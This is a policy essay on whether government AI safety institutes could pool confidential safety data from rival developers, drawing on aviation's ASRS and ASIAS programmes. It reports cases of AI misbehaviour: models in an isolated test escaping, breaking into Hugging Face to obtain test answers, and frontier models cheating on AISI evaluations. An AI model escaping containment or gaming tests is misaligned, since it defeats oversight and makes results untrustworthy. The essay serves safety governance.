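# Could Government AI Safety Institutes Pool Safety Data from Rival Developers?

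## What would a trusted intermediary for AI safety data do?

A trusted intermediary is a body that receives confidential data from competitors and gives back only findings that do not identify any of them. MITRE, a non-profit research corporation, does this for American aviation. Competing airlines give it internal safety records through the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) programme. MITRE keeps the records in de-identified form (without names or details that could reveal the source) and searches the combined data for safety trends. The programme's overview, *Aviation Safety Information Analysis & Sharing*, cites greater airline participation as a practical reason for de-identifying the records.

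No public body pools safety data from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Commerce Department's testing centre, now named CAISI, look like natural candidates because both already test frontier models. Whether either could pool data from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, as MITRE does for airlines, depends first on what the intermediary would need to do.

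### What developers know and rarely share

A developer's safety data consists of test results, reports of incidents and near misses, and records of which safeguards worked or failed. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) counts both near misses and events that caused harm as incidents.

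A channel for sharing some of this material already exists. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, described it in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), slides for a workshop of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Forum's categories are weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks (inputs that get a model past its safety rules); threats from people trying to steal or tamper with models; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons or advanced hacking.

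A fuller record might include incidents like one from July 2026. OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of two models, one of them unreleased, in an environment isolated from the internet. The models exploited previously unknown software flaws, reached a computer with internet access and broke into Hugging Face, a public repository of AI models and datasets, to get the answers to the test. According to *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026), a commentary from the Washington think tank CNAS, OpenAI seems to have learned of the escape only about a week later, when Hugging Face publicly described the attack.

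The break-in became public because it did some harm to an outside company. If the models had got no further than OpenAI's own network, it would have been a near miss, and a rival running similar tests would have wanted to know nearly everything about it. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) lists questions left open after the incident: how strong the isolation was, what prompts and incentives the models had, how OpenAI detected the breach and how long that took, and whether anything similar had happened before. A competitor with the answers could check its own test environment.

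That argument assumes that different developers' models fail in the same ways, and some evidence suggests they do. CNAS cites AISI evaluations from the same month, in which every frontier model tested cheated or tried to. If developers share a fault, they can learn from one another's failed fixes. This is still an inference about what pooling could achieve, because the same fix may not work on models that are built differently, even if they share the fault.

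Commercial secrecy is one reason developers share so little safety data. A good account of a failed safeguard may reveal how capable an unreleased model is, how the company tests it and roughly when it will ship. In *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (November 2025), Egan, Michaels and Withers wrote that voluntary sharing with US government agencies already faced hurdles, and they expected it to prove insufficient as transparency became more costly for the companies.

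Developers also fear blame and lawsuits. A company that reports an incident may gain a reputation for building unsafe systems. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) suggests that confidential reporting could reduce this risk. Arnold and Llerena add that companies that volunteer information face more scrutiny than those that keep quiet, as long as reporting is voluntary. State laws add little pressure to report. California, New York and Illinois require frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents", but three of the four categories in those laws require actual harm, and the fourth requires both deception by the model and a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena conclude that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report even the Hugging Face break-in. It is even easier for a company to keep quiet about an escape that stays inside its own systems.

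Antitrust law is the remaining obstacle. Authorities distrust private dealings between competitors because companies that know each other's plans can stop competing, for instance by fixing prices or all holding back a product. Safety talks between AI developers could look like collusion, especially if they concern unreleased models or end in a joint decision to delay one. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, thinks that much of this cooperation would survive a legal challenge, but that legal uncertainty alone can deter a cautious company. He points to a 2025 joint safety evaluation by OpenAI and Anthropic that covered only publicly released models, possibly because of this uncertainty.

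### From one company's report to a shared finding

An intermediary would let developers learn from each other without any of them telling a rival anything directly. In outline:

1. A developer sends the intermediary a confidential report, say of a model that got out of its test environment. This is the reporting step.
2. The intermediary's staff check the report, go back to the developer with questions and then de-identify it.
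3. Analysts compare it with reports from other developers and look for patterns, such as the same weakness in the same kind of test environment.
4. The findings go back to all the developers, and perhaps to the public. This is the return step.

The intermediary would check each report before de-identifying it, because staff cannot question a source they do not know. It would then have to keep the source confidential. Removing the company's name may not be enough if the incident is distinctive. The usual remedy is aggregation, combining records from several sources so that only totals, averages or common patterns show. However, this removes detail that a rival's engineers may need.

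Plans for AI incident reporting often leave out sending findings back to the developers. The Frontier Model Forum's slides distinguish information sharing, which is continuous and runs in several directions, from incident reporting, a formal notice that typically goes one way, from industry to an authority. If a government only collects notices, it may learn a good deal while developers learn nothing from one another. Receiving findings is also the most obvious reason for developers to keep reporting voluntarily.

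### MITRE and the two institutes

MITRE runs federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), privately run bodies that work for the US government under conflict-of-interest rules. According to ASIAS, MITRE has been a trusted partner to government, industry and academia since the aviation programme began. MITRE also already works in AI, through a partnership with NIST on AI research centres.

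The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is a research organisation inside the government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). It says it has more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year and access to leading models before their release.

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) is part of NIST, within the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and took its present name in autumn 2026. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as industry's main point of contact in government for testing and collaborative research. In July 2026, CNAS put CAISSI's annual appropriation at roughly $10 million, compared with about $88 million for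 AISI.

### Why pooling is a separate job

Debate about the institutes tends to conflate several jobs. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reported that in August 2026 Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended the country's voluntary system of testing before release and declined to rule out legislation. Making that testing compulsory would not, by itself, let any developer learn from what its rivals had found.

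When an institute tests a model, it produces its own data on how the model behaves on the institute's tasks, but it doesn't learn what recently went wrong inside the company. Some of AISI's work partly resembles pooling. Its first *Frontier AI Trends Report* presents aggregated results from two years of evaluations. According to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, one finding is that the strength of safeguards varies substantially across developers. AISI thus shares combined findings, as an intermediary would, but they come from its own tests rather than from developers' confidential reports.

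A licensing body decides whether a product may enter or stay on the market. An accident investigator reconstructs a single event and establishes its cause, which usually means saying whose product failed. An intermediary that pools safety data handles many events, most of them small, and has to remove the developers' names.

These jobs can conflict. Wei and Heim found that few reporting systems in the nine safety-critical industries they examined serve both learning and accountability, since a company that expects a fine will hesitate to report. Agencies without regulatory power tend to win more trust for that reason. *Beyond Training* (2026) draws a similar lesson from aviation, where airlines, regulators and accident investigators are separate bodies. Without that separation, it argues, operators tend to suppress incident reports or regulators tend to politicise them. Neither work shows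 that a testing institute cannot also pool data. The conflict is greatest when the body that receives a report can punish the sender or answers to someone who can.

### Who wants a government body in this role

The closest proposal is *Message Incoming*, a memo that Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) wrote for the Federation of American Scientists. They asked Congress to set up a voluntary AI incident hub, probably at NIST, at a cost of $10–25 million a year. They modelled it on the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), the confidential scheme that NASA runs for US aviation. They argued that NIST suited the role because it works closely with companies and does not regulate them. A contributor could reveal its identity only to the hub's staff. To keep its privileged access to the pooled data, it would have to let the hub share a redacted version of its report with other contributors.

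This design has a reporting step, a return step and an incentive that links them, but its protection for companies that report is weak. The hub's staff might pass incidents to the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which both enforce antitrust law, and the memo offers only "steps" to minimise retribution against companies that came forward. It does not explain how a redacted report would hide its source when only a few companies could have written it.

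Other proposals cover part of this role. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) favours government-run reporting of harmful events, with summaries that could go to industry and the public but also to enforcement agencies. At the NIST workshop, Carnegie Mellon University's *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (2026) proposed a compulsory federal repository alongside a de-identified channel for engineers and whistleblowers. In Britain, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, urged DSIT to set up incident reporting so that ministers would no longer learn of new harms from the news. That proposal was meant to inform the government, and sharing reports with rival developers would be a further step.

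Two bills in Congress would give the Commerce Department an oversight role. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June 2026, would give developers seven days to notify the Commerce Secretary of certain incidents. According to PolicyRisk's summary, *AI Incident Reporting Act*, the public could not see the reports, but the Secretary could use them for enforcement. The FRONTIER Act, introduced a month later, would create a confidential reporting channel at Commerce and let the Secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The blog post *Congress moves at tech pace* objects that the department would receive reports without any power to investigate them, whereas in aviation, different bodies handle confidential reporting and crash investigation.

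Some critics think a voluntary intermediary would be too weak. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) calls for a legal duty to report, arguing that frontier AI, like nuclear power and aviation, poses extreme risks to national security. CNAS also wants mandatory reporting, including for models that companies use only internally.

Others look to industry. Simpson, Ortega and Trager's *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) argues from the examples of aviation and nuclear power that industry consortia can do much to improve safety. The Linux Foundation has proposed SAFE, an industry-run exchange for AI incidents that would admit governments only as "non-controlling observers". Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, objects in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?* that SAFE lacks what makes ASRS work, a public intermediary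 with no commercial stake and no power to punish. He wants reports kept confidential, lessons made public and international institutions involved. A reader, Justin Philip Flores, replied that pilots file reports partly because doing so gives them limited immunity, which lawmakers are unlikely to offer AI companies after a summer of escapes. Flores added that air traffic controllers can see an aircraft stray without waiting for a report, while an AI overseer that relies on volunteered evidence cannot see what companies don't report.

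None of these critics rejects AISI or CAISSI by name as a data pool, and there was little for them to reject. No published plan appears to work out in full how either institute would collect rival developers' confidential safety data, de-identify it and return the findings. A plan of that kind would have to pass five tests:

- A mandate to pool. The institute needs authority to collect reports from several developers and send findings back, which is more than authority to test their models.
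- A steady supply of data. Developers need a duty or a lasting incentive to report, near misses included, and to go on doing so when it becomes inconvenient.
- Secrecy and independence. The institute has to be able to keep reports from the public, from enforcement agencies and from politicians who might use them.
- Workable anonymity. The findings must be specific enough to act on, yet not so specific that a reader can guess which of a handful of companies they came from.
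- Antitrust safety. Sending data through the institute must not expose developers to the same legal risk as sending it to each other.

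## How do aviation's intermediaries collect and return safety data?

Two programmes pool safety information for American aviation. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) takes reports from individuals, mostly pilots, while ASIAS takes bulk data from airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates the industry, pays for both and has agreed, with narrow exceptions, not to find out who reported what.

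### Why pilots would not report to the regulator

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner descending towards Dulles airport, near Washington, hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks before, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and just missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but according to NASA's *CALLBACK* (2026), the ASRS newsletter, there was no system for passing such warnings to pilots at other airlines. Linda Connell, who ran ASRS until 2018, says in *Safety through confidentiality*, an interview for the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, that United had also told the FAA, which said it didn't know what to do with the information.

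The FAA opened its own reporting programme in the spring of 1975. Connell says that six months later it had received no reports. Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, traced the distrust of the agency partly to an earlier FAA study of near midair collisions. Contributors to that study believed that the agency had kept the results from them and had manipulated or left out some of the data. The FAA could also fine pilots or suspend their licences, so anyone who reported their own mistake was telling the agency that might punish them for it. The Air Line Pilots Association, a pilots' union, told the FAA that the agency could not be the one to receive the reports.

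NASA was more acceptable. Its Ames Research Center in California already studied human error in flying, and NASA had no power over anyone's licence. In August 1975 the two agencies agreed that NASA would receive and analyse the reports. According to Eisenbraun, the industry gave its support on condition that the FAA leave the names of airlines, and the make and model of aircraft, out of the database. That must have made it harder to spot a fault in one type of aircraft. The restriction on models seems to have lapsed since, because NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* lists a search for incidents involving one particular fault on the Boeing 737.

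ASRS opened in April 1976. In its first quarter it received 1,464 reports and sent out 130 bulletins about possible hazards, according to *NASA aviation safety reporting system*. The switch from the FAA to NASA as recipient probably doesn't explain the whole increase in reports. Connell credits the FAA's deputy administrator, James Dow, with insisting on strong immunity for people who reported, and the main pilots' and controllers' organisations now recommended the scheme to their members. Still, pilots who would not report to a regulator did report to a research agency in the same government, and the British and American AI institutes are closer to research agencies than to regulators.

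### The path of one report

Suppose a pilot at Los Angeles International Airport turns towards a closed stretch of pavement because rain has made the painted "X" on it hard to see. No harm results, and she reports the incident to NASA online or by post. Her name and contact details go on the form's detachable identification strip.

Two analysts read the report within five working days. NASA's staff are mostly experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, so they can distinguish hazards from mere complaints. They first look for evidence of a crime or an accident. They must send evidence of a crime to the Justice Department and the FAA, while accident reports go to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator. NASA does not remove the names from these reports before sending them. The analysts also look for hazards that someone needs to know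 about immediately.

If a report is unclear, an analyst may telephone the pilot. According to Eisenbraun, about 16% of reports needed a call in 1979, and analysts reached roughly 70% of those reporters. Analysts have to call early because NASA later erases its record of who filed the report. It sends the identification strip back to the pilot as a receipt without keeping a copy, deletes anything else in the text that might identify the pilot, and destroys the original. Connell said in 2018 that ASRS had never exposed a reporter's identity, and the FAA's 2021 guidance says the same.

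Analysts combine several reports of one event into a single record and code it in a standard vocabulary. When Connell left, only about 7% of reports were reaching the public database, though NASA keeps a broad classification of all of them. The published versions often replace the airport's name with "ZZZ".

Findings go back to the industry in several forms. *CALLBACK* prints extracts from reports with lessons that others might draw. Researchers can search the database, and NASA carries out longer studies for the FAA. When a report describes an immediate hazard, NASA can send an alert to whoever is able to fix it. In 2023 it sent one about the markings at Los Angeles, and the airport replied that it would enlarge the painted X and move it closer to the runway edge. NASA had no power to order the change. Charles Billings, one of the founders of ASRS, approved of this limit, arguing that a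 reporting system keeps its credibility by staying out of decisions about costs and benefits, which belong to the people who run aviation.

NASA received about 400 reports a month in the scheme's early days and 106,087 in 2023, or about 8,800 a month. By April 2026 it was generally receiving more than 10,000 a month. By then it had received over 2.3 million reports in total and issued more than 8,150 alerts. Some of the growth comes from airlines, which can forward copies of reports that their staff have filed internally.

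Even 2.3 million reports cannot show how common a hazard is. NASA's *ASRS: The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems* says that voluntary reports are not a representative sample of all the events that occur. If reports of confusing taxiway markings double, the markings may have got worse, or more pilots may have started reporting them after reading about them in the newsletter. An AI intermediary that relied on voluntary incident reports would have the same difficulty comparing one year with the next.

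### How far the protection goes

Pilots can report to ASRS confidentially. Under the FAA's current guidance, *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the FAA will not ask NASA for reports that could identify anyone, and NASA will not hand them over. A federal regulation also forbids the FAA to use a report, or anything derived from one, in enforcement, unless the report concerns a crime or an accident.

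The other protection applies when the FAA learns of a violation independently, say from a controller who saw it. The agency may still investigate and record that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not fine her or suspend her certificate if:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it involved no crime, no accident and no sign that she was unfit or unqualified to fly;
- the FAA has not found her in violation during the previous five years;
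- she can prove that she reported to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of when she knew or should have known about it.

The returned identification strip is her proof that she met the deadline.

This immunity originally protected everyone involved in a reported incident. In 1979 the head of the FAA, Langhorne Bond, tried to abolish it. He told Congress that it had blocked 116 cases against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, a period in which the FAA completed 324. He said at least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation. Defenders of ASRS replied that abuse was rare and that only about 3% of reports had anything to do with enforcement. After a congressional hearing, the FAA compromised by keeping the immunity for the person who files the report and dropping it for everyone else.

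Bond's figures may have overstated the damage, since the chairman of the House subcommittee found that more than a quarter of it came from the FAA missing its own deadline for checking with NASA. But the FAA did lose some cases because of the protection, which gave it a reason to want the protection narrowed. People also file for reasons other than immunity. Connell said about 42% of reports had nothing to do with broken rules.

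If AI developers reported under similar rules, including the exclusion of accidents, OpenAI might have had no protection for the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which harmed another company and might count as a crime. An escape that stayed inside OpenAI's own network would probably have been protected.

### What airlines send to ASIAS

ASIAS draws on two main kinds of confidential data. The first is flight-recorder data, including speeds, heights and control settings, which many airlines routinely download from each flight under a voluntary programme called Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA). The second is written reports that pilots, mechanics, dispatchers and cabin crew submit to their own airline through the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP). ASAP rests on an agreement between the airline, the union and the FAA, and gives staff limited immunity.

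A flight recorder shows that an aircraft came in too fast, even if nobody reported it, and a pilot's report may explain why. MITRE adds radar tracks, weather records and air traffic procedures to make the account of the flight as full as it can. According to ASIAS, members did not agree to let analysts link different records of the same flight until 2015, eight years after the program started. They may have taken so long because attaching a radar track to a recorder file makes it much easier to work out whose flight it was.

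*FAA's Safety Data Analysis and Sharing System Shows Progress* (Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, 2013) described airlines as removing crew and company names before sending their data. ASIAS now describes de-identification as part of its own intake. On either account, MITRE must be able to tell which data came from which airline, because an airline can log in to a secure website and view its own. MITRE therefore keeps at least enough of the link between data and source to serve each airline separately, and promises not to reveal it, whereas NASA destroys that link for reports submitted to ASRS.

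Raw data from different companies are hard to combine. In 2013 the auditors found that airlines sorted their ASAP reports into inconsistent categories, so MITRE had to translate the reports into a common vocabulary and use software to reclassify them. Some flight-recorder data never arrived because sensors had failed. One airline captured only 60 to 75% of its data each month because it had too few maintenance staff to download the rest. The FAA and MITRE could point out such problems and ask for improvements but could not require them.

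Frontier developers would probably start with less in common than airlines did. Airlines fly a limited number of aircraft types, with similar recorders, under one set of rules. AI companies don't yet share a definition of a near miss, so an intermediary would have to write one before it could count near misses.

### Who approves a study, and what the FAA may see

Each member signs a memorandum of understanding with MITRE that covers how it will collect, store, use and pass on the data. In the arrangement the auditors described, MITRE could run each analysis only with the approval of an Executive Board drawn from the FAA, NASA, airlines, manufacturers and unions, so the companies and workers who supplied the data had a say in its use. The structure has changed somewhat since 2024, when ASIAS became part of a larger body, the United States Aerospace Safety Team. A working group now first assesses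 each possible hazard, and a joint safety team then decides whether to enter it in a national register and study it further.

The FAA has seats on these bodies but only limited access to the data. Corey Stephens, an FAA analyst, said in AeroSafety World's *Peripheral Vision* (2015) that the agency could not see individual operators' data and could not use what it learned in a study group for enforcement. In 2013 about 70 FAA accounts had access to confidential ASIAS data, mostly those of programme managers and members of the joint safety bodies. Inspectors who oversee individual airlines generally had no access, though a few joined studies under strict non-disclosure rules.

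Inspectors weren't happy with this. Among those who knew of ASIAS and answered the auditors' survey, 74% thought that national trends would improve their oversight. Trends could help even without names. If several airlines were having trouble with one type of aircraft, an inspector could check that type at the airline he oversaw. The FAA had promised to share such trends by 2010, then postponed this to the end of 2015. In a follow-up audit, the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General (2021) found that inspectors still didn't have them.

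Some of that delay may be bureaucratic, since FAA offices disagreed about what ASIAS was for. But it also shows how strictly a trusted intermediary may have to limit what the regulator sees. Airline inspectors did not receive even de-identified trends, which could not have been used to convict anyone. A government that set up a similar pool for AI would face the same complaint from its own officials, and probably sooner, because few of them have any other source of information about what happens inside the companies.

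### What comes back to the airlines

The most routine product is a benchmark, which ASIAS introduced in 2010. MITRE calculates how often an event occurs across the membership, such as an approach to landing that is too fast or too steep. Each airline can then compare its own rate with that norm. An airline whose rate is twice as high knows it has a problem, but not which rivals are doing better.

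Benchmarks are most useful to operators with little data of their own. Suppose a dangerous event happens once in 10,000 flights. A business operator that makes 1,000 flights a year, a lot for that sector, would see the event about once a decade and could learn almost nothing from it. By January 2013 ASIAS had recorder data from more than nine million flights, which would include about 900 such events. NBAA, the trade association for business aviation, makes much the same argument to persuade its members to join.

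Members can also propose a directed study, an investigation of one hazard. The teams that conduct these studies see more of the raw data than ordinary members see on the website. Results go to the members and to joint government-industry safety teams, which decide what to recommend. People outside ASIAS may learn of a finding only through approved channels, such as a public safety alert from the FAA.

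Airlines and other operators also meet in person twice a year at InfoShare, a closed meeting where they tell each other directly about their problems and the solutions they have tried. About 800 people attended in 2015. Steve Charbonneau, who was recruiting business operators to ASIAS at the time, called it probably the most outstanding part of membership. The pooled database evidently doesn't replace these conversations, and MITRE's analysts use what they hear at InfoShare to decide what to search for. AI developers would need legal advice before holding a similar meeting.

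### The terrain-warning study

The first directed study shows the whole process. Airliners carry a system that warns pilots when they are in danger of flying into the ground. Pilots in Northern California were reporting more and more warnings that seemed wrong or overcautious. McCollum's *Pioneering Partnership Celebrates 15 Years of Advancing Aviation Safety*, written for MITRE, explains that this was dangerous because crews who hear too many false alarms may stop reacting to real ones.

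A single airline might have blamed its own equipment or crews for the warnings. MITRE's analysts combined several data sources and identified what was setting off the warnings when aircraft were not at risk. They then used that pattern to find other places in the country with frequent warnings.

ASIAS finished the study in 2008. The results went to the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), a partnership of government and industry that has worked on airline safety since 1997. CAST used them to develop three safety measures and adopted the first in 2009. Such measures are voluntary and may involve new flight procedures, redesigned instruments or extra training, depending on the hazard.

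In 2014 CAST adopted three more measures after ASIAS analysed departures in which aircraft had strayed from their assigned routes. These were its first measures based wholly on ASIAS data, and no earlier accident or incident had prompted them. Other work has been slower. In 2022 ASIAS analysts helped the FAA and industry redesign an approach to one of Denver's runways to keep arriving aircraft further from traffic on the parallel runway. That ended about ten years of efforts to reduce the risk of collision there.

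### Why competing airlines agreed

Sources differ on how many members ASIAS started with. McCollum reports that four airlines agreed to share data in October 2007, while ASIAS says seven signed memoranda and the 2013 audit gives 11 original members. Membership had grown to 44 airlines by the time of the audit and, according to McCollum, to 46 by the programme's fifteenth year, covering more than 99% of US airline operations. ASIAS now has over 220 operators, but that total includes operators of business jets, other general aviation aircraft and helicopters.

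A company can join a voluntary scheme and contribute only some of its data, so membership counts overstated how complete the aviation pool was. In 2013, the 44 member airlines accounted for 95% of operations, but only 24 of them sent flight-recorder data, which covered about 41% of operations. Some small aircraft types that made more than 100,000 flights a year were missing altogether.

MITRE's legal status was one reason to trust it. The MITRE centre that runs ASIAS is an FFRDC sponsored by the FAA. Federal procurement rules require such a centre to work in the public interest and to be free of organisational conflicts of interest. They also say it should not use its privileged access to information to compete with private companies. An airline that gives MITRE its records therefore need not worry that MITRE will compete with it or sell what it learns to another airline.

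FFRDC status would not keep the data from the regulator, however, because the same rules expect a centre to be open with its sponsoring agency, here the FAA. Their agreements with MITRE protect the airlines. Under them, each airline still owns its data, no other member can see the data directly, and nobody may use the data for commercial, competitive or punitive purposes or in a lawsuit.

Keeping the data at MITRE also puts them out of reach of freedom-of-information requests. Jeff Mittelman, a MITRE engineer on the programme, told AeroSafety World that such requests were not an issue because the FAA did not possess the data. However, McCollum mentions that the FAA plans to modernise and migrate the system, with a new role for MITRE, and ASIAS began to deploy new technology in 2025. If the airlines' records were moved to the FAA's own computers, Mittelman's argument would no longer hold.

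Airlines would then depend more on a protection that already covers safety information held by the FAA. A federal statute, 49 U.S.C. 40123, lets the agency withhold volunteered information if it finds that disclosure would discourage people from volunteering more. The FAA applies the statute by designating particular kinds of information as protected under a regulation, 14 CFR Part 193. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP)* (2003) designated the reports that airline staff file, after the agency had published a draft and answered comments. One of the airlines' two main data sources had therefore been legally protected for four years when ASIAS began.

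Airlines also had reasons to join ASIAS that did not come from statute. Membership was free, and many airlines already collected recorder data and staff reports for their own use, so joining mostly meant sending a copy. Airlines, unions and the FAA had worked together in CAST for ten years and had seen the cooperation produce results. After a Colgan Air flight crashed near Buffalo in 2009, the FAA also put some pressure on airlines by publicly urging them to set up the voluntary programmes that feed ASIAS.

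The promises seem to have been kept. Stephens said in 2015 that members had left because of mergers and bankruptcies, but never because anyone had misused their data. He and Charbonneau were recruiting at the time, so they had reason to describe the record favorably. Still, almost the whole industry stayed, even though airlines are free to leave and a scandal would probably have led some to do so.

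### Has ASIAS made flying safer?

ASIAS cannot have caused the 83% fall in US commercial aviation's fatal accident rate over about ten years, though articles about ASIAS often mention it. According to CAST's own timeline, CAST reported the fall in autumn 2007, just as ASIAS was getting its charter. MITRE's programme manager, Edward Walsh, credits CAST. AeroSafety World dates the fall to 1998–2008, but even those dates would leave ASIAS only about a year, and it spent most of that year on its first study.

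CAST got its results by studying the causes of accidents and persuading airlines to adopt remedies voluntarily. The 83% figure is therefore evidence that competitors and their regulator can make flying safer by working together, but it is weak evidence about the value of a confidential data pool. They built the pool later, because accidents had become too rare to learn much from.

The same rarity makes the later record hard to interpret. Between the Colgan crash in February 2009 and January 2025, no US airline had an accident on that scale. This is consistent with ASIAS working, but better aircraft and training, CAST's continuing work and the airline safety law that Congress passed after Colgan could also explain it. With so few crashes, nobody can separate these effects. NASA likewise calls the number of accidents prevented by ASRS unknowable.

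Between 2007 and the 2013 audit, CAST identified 76 safety measures, five of which came from confidential ASIAS data. That is a modest share for six years' work, though the programme was young and one good measure can improve safety more than many minor ones. ASIAS data have since contributed to further measures and to several FAA safety alerts, on subjects such as taking off with the flaps in the wrong position.

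ASIAS has been less successful at prediction. The FAA wanted it to find risks before they caused any incident, and the agency's 2013 plan scheduled the necessary tools through 2018. By 2021, the FAA did not expect to have them fully in place until 2025. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General also found that the FAA had no robust way to prioritize requests for analysis.

In January 2025 an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided over the Potomac River near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. It was the deadliest US aviation accident in more than two decades, according to Air Data News' *NTSB cites FAA failures in fatal mid air collision near Washington*. The NTSB found that helicopters and commercial aircraft had come close to each other near the airport 15,214 times between October 2021 and December 2024. Its chair, Jennifer Homendy,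 said the data came from a voluntary safety reporting system that the FAA "could have used any time", FlightGlobal reported.

Axios' *D.C. helicopter, jet collision fueled by array of failures, NTSB say* (2026) lists many factors that contributed to the crash, including a helicopter route that the FAA had placed too close to the jets' approach path. But one of the NTSB's main criticisms was the failure to use the data. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* faults the FAA for not analysing the close encounters sufficiently or acting in time, and for ignoring recommendations from local controllers.

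These criticisms concern the FAA and the Army, and they don't show that MITRE's analysts did their job badly. But they weaken any claim that an industry that collects data on near misses will act on it. Aviation had more safety data, and more experience sharing it, than AI developers are likely to have for years, yet the industry still missed thousands of warnings at an airport in the capital.

Some warnings may never have entered the record. According to the Washington Examiner's *NTSB: FAA failures set the stage for deadly DC midair crash*, the board heard that air traffic staff feared retaliation and that managers often discouraged reports because they made the facility look bad. Those controllers had their own confidential reporting programme, but it could not help with incidents that their managers had talked them out of reporting.

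## What may the American centre do, and what do developers give it?

Five developers let CAISSI test their models before release, often with the safeguards reduced or removed. The known terms of their agreements do not mention incident reports, and CAISSI's published orders do not require it to collect any. Since October 2026 the US government has begun to build a channel for such reports, but it is centred mostly on other offices.

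### What CAISSI's orders leave out

CAISSI's task list comes from a press release. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, issued it when he renamed the centre in June 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* gives the new centre these main jobs:

- write guidelines and best practices for AI security, and help industry develop voluntary standards;
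- sign voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, especially in hacking, biology and chemical weapons;
- assess American and foreign AI systems, including possible back doors in models from adversaries;
- work on evaluations with other departments and the intelligence agencies;
- represent US interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology.

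The list does not mention incident reports or passing lessons from one developer to another. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration then told CAISI to study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points and, "as appropriate", to publish the results, according to a letter from Congressman Ro Khanna released by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026).

Egan and colleagues reviewed the Action Plan that November and called it a high-level blueprint that left unanswered questions about who had the authority to do what. They recommended a mechanism for reviewing incidents and learning from them, which suggests that the plan had not created one. They also wanted CAISI to help the White House prepare a plan for compulsory information sharing in case voluntary sharing failed. Both ideas were about informing the government rather than other developers.

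An official who wanted to start a pool could still justify it under the mandate. Commerce wants CAISI to carry out "collaborative research" with industry, and a study of why test environments fail, based on several developers' records, would fit. It would also help CAISI write best practices. But a later official could read the mandate more narrowly, and the commerce secretary, who set these tasks in a press release, could change them the same way.

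The closest thing to an instruction is a set of voluntary practices that NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published in October 2026 for handling incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes the guidance as creating channels for sharing information about incidents and near misses with the three agencies.

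The guidance also defines a "control incident" as an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take, and so compromises the limits or human oversight its operator had put in place. Such an event counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. If an attacker directed the agent, for example by hiding instructions in a web page, the event is not a control incident. A control near miss is an event that stopped short of an incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

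An intermediary could use definitions like these instead of writing its own. Developers are free to ignore the guidance, but those that follow it would preserve evidence, keep tamper-proof logs, find the root cause of each incident and write a report afterwards, which would also produce good material for a pool.

Hoefer expects a body of such reports to show which control failures recur and which safeguards catch them. He lists evaluators, standards bodies, insurers, courts and policymakers among those who would benefit. He describes no procedure for sending combined findings back to the developers. He also does not say whether CAISI would handle the reports that reach NIST, though it is the part of NIST that knows these companies best.

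### Money, staff and a missing statute

Pooling would be expensive for an office of CAISSI's size. Federal Budget IQ, which tracks federal spending, quotes the statement accompanying the 2026 appropriations as providing "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research and "up to" $10 million for CAISSI. CAISSI could therefore receive less than $10 million.

In July 2026 Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put CAISI's actual funds for the year at about $15 million, including $5 million that was half of a two-year loan from a federal technology fund. It also reported that AISI had more than three times as many staff as CAISI. In November an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), reported that the centre had lost staff.

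Croxton and colleagues estimate that the incident hub they proposed for NIST would cost $10–25 million a year. Even the low end would take two-thirds of CAISSI's 2026 funding, leaving little for testing models. CAISSI could start with a smaller pilot, perhaps on a single subject such as escapes from test environments. Its staff would probably have to come from the evaluation teams, because checking incident reports requires knowing how models are tested.

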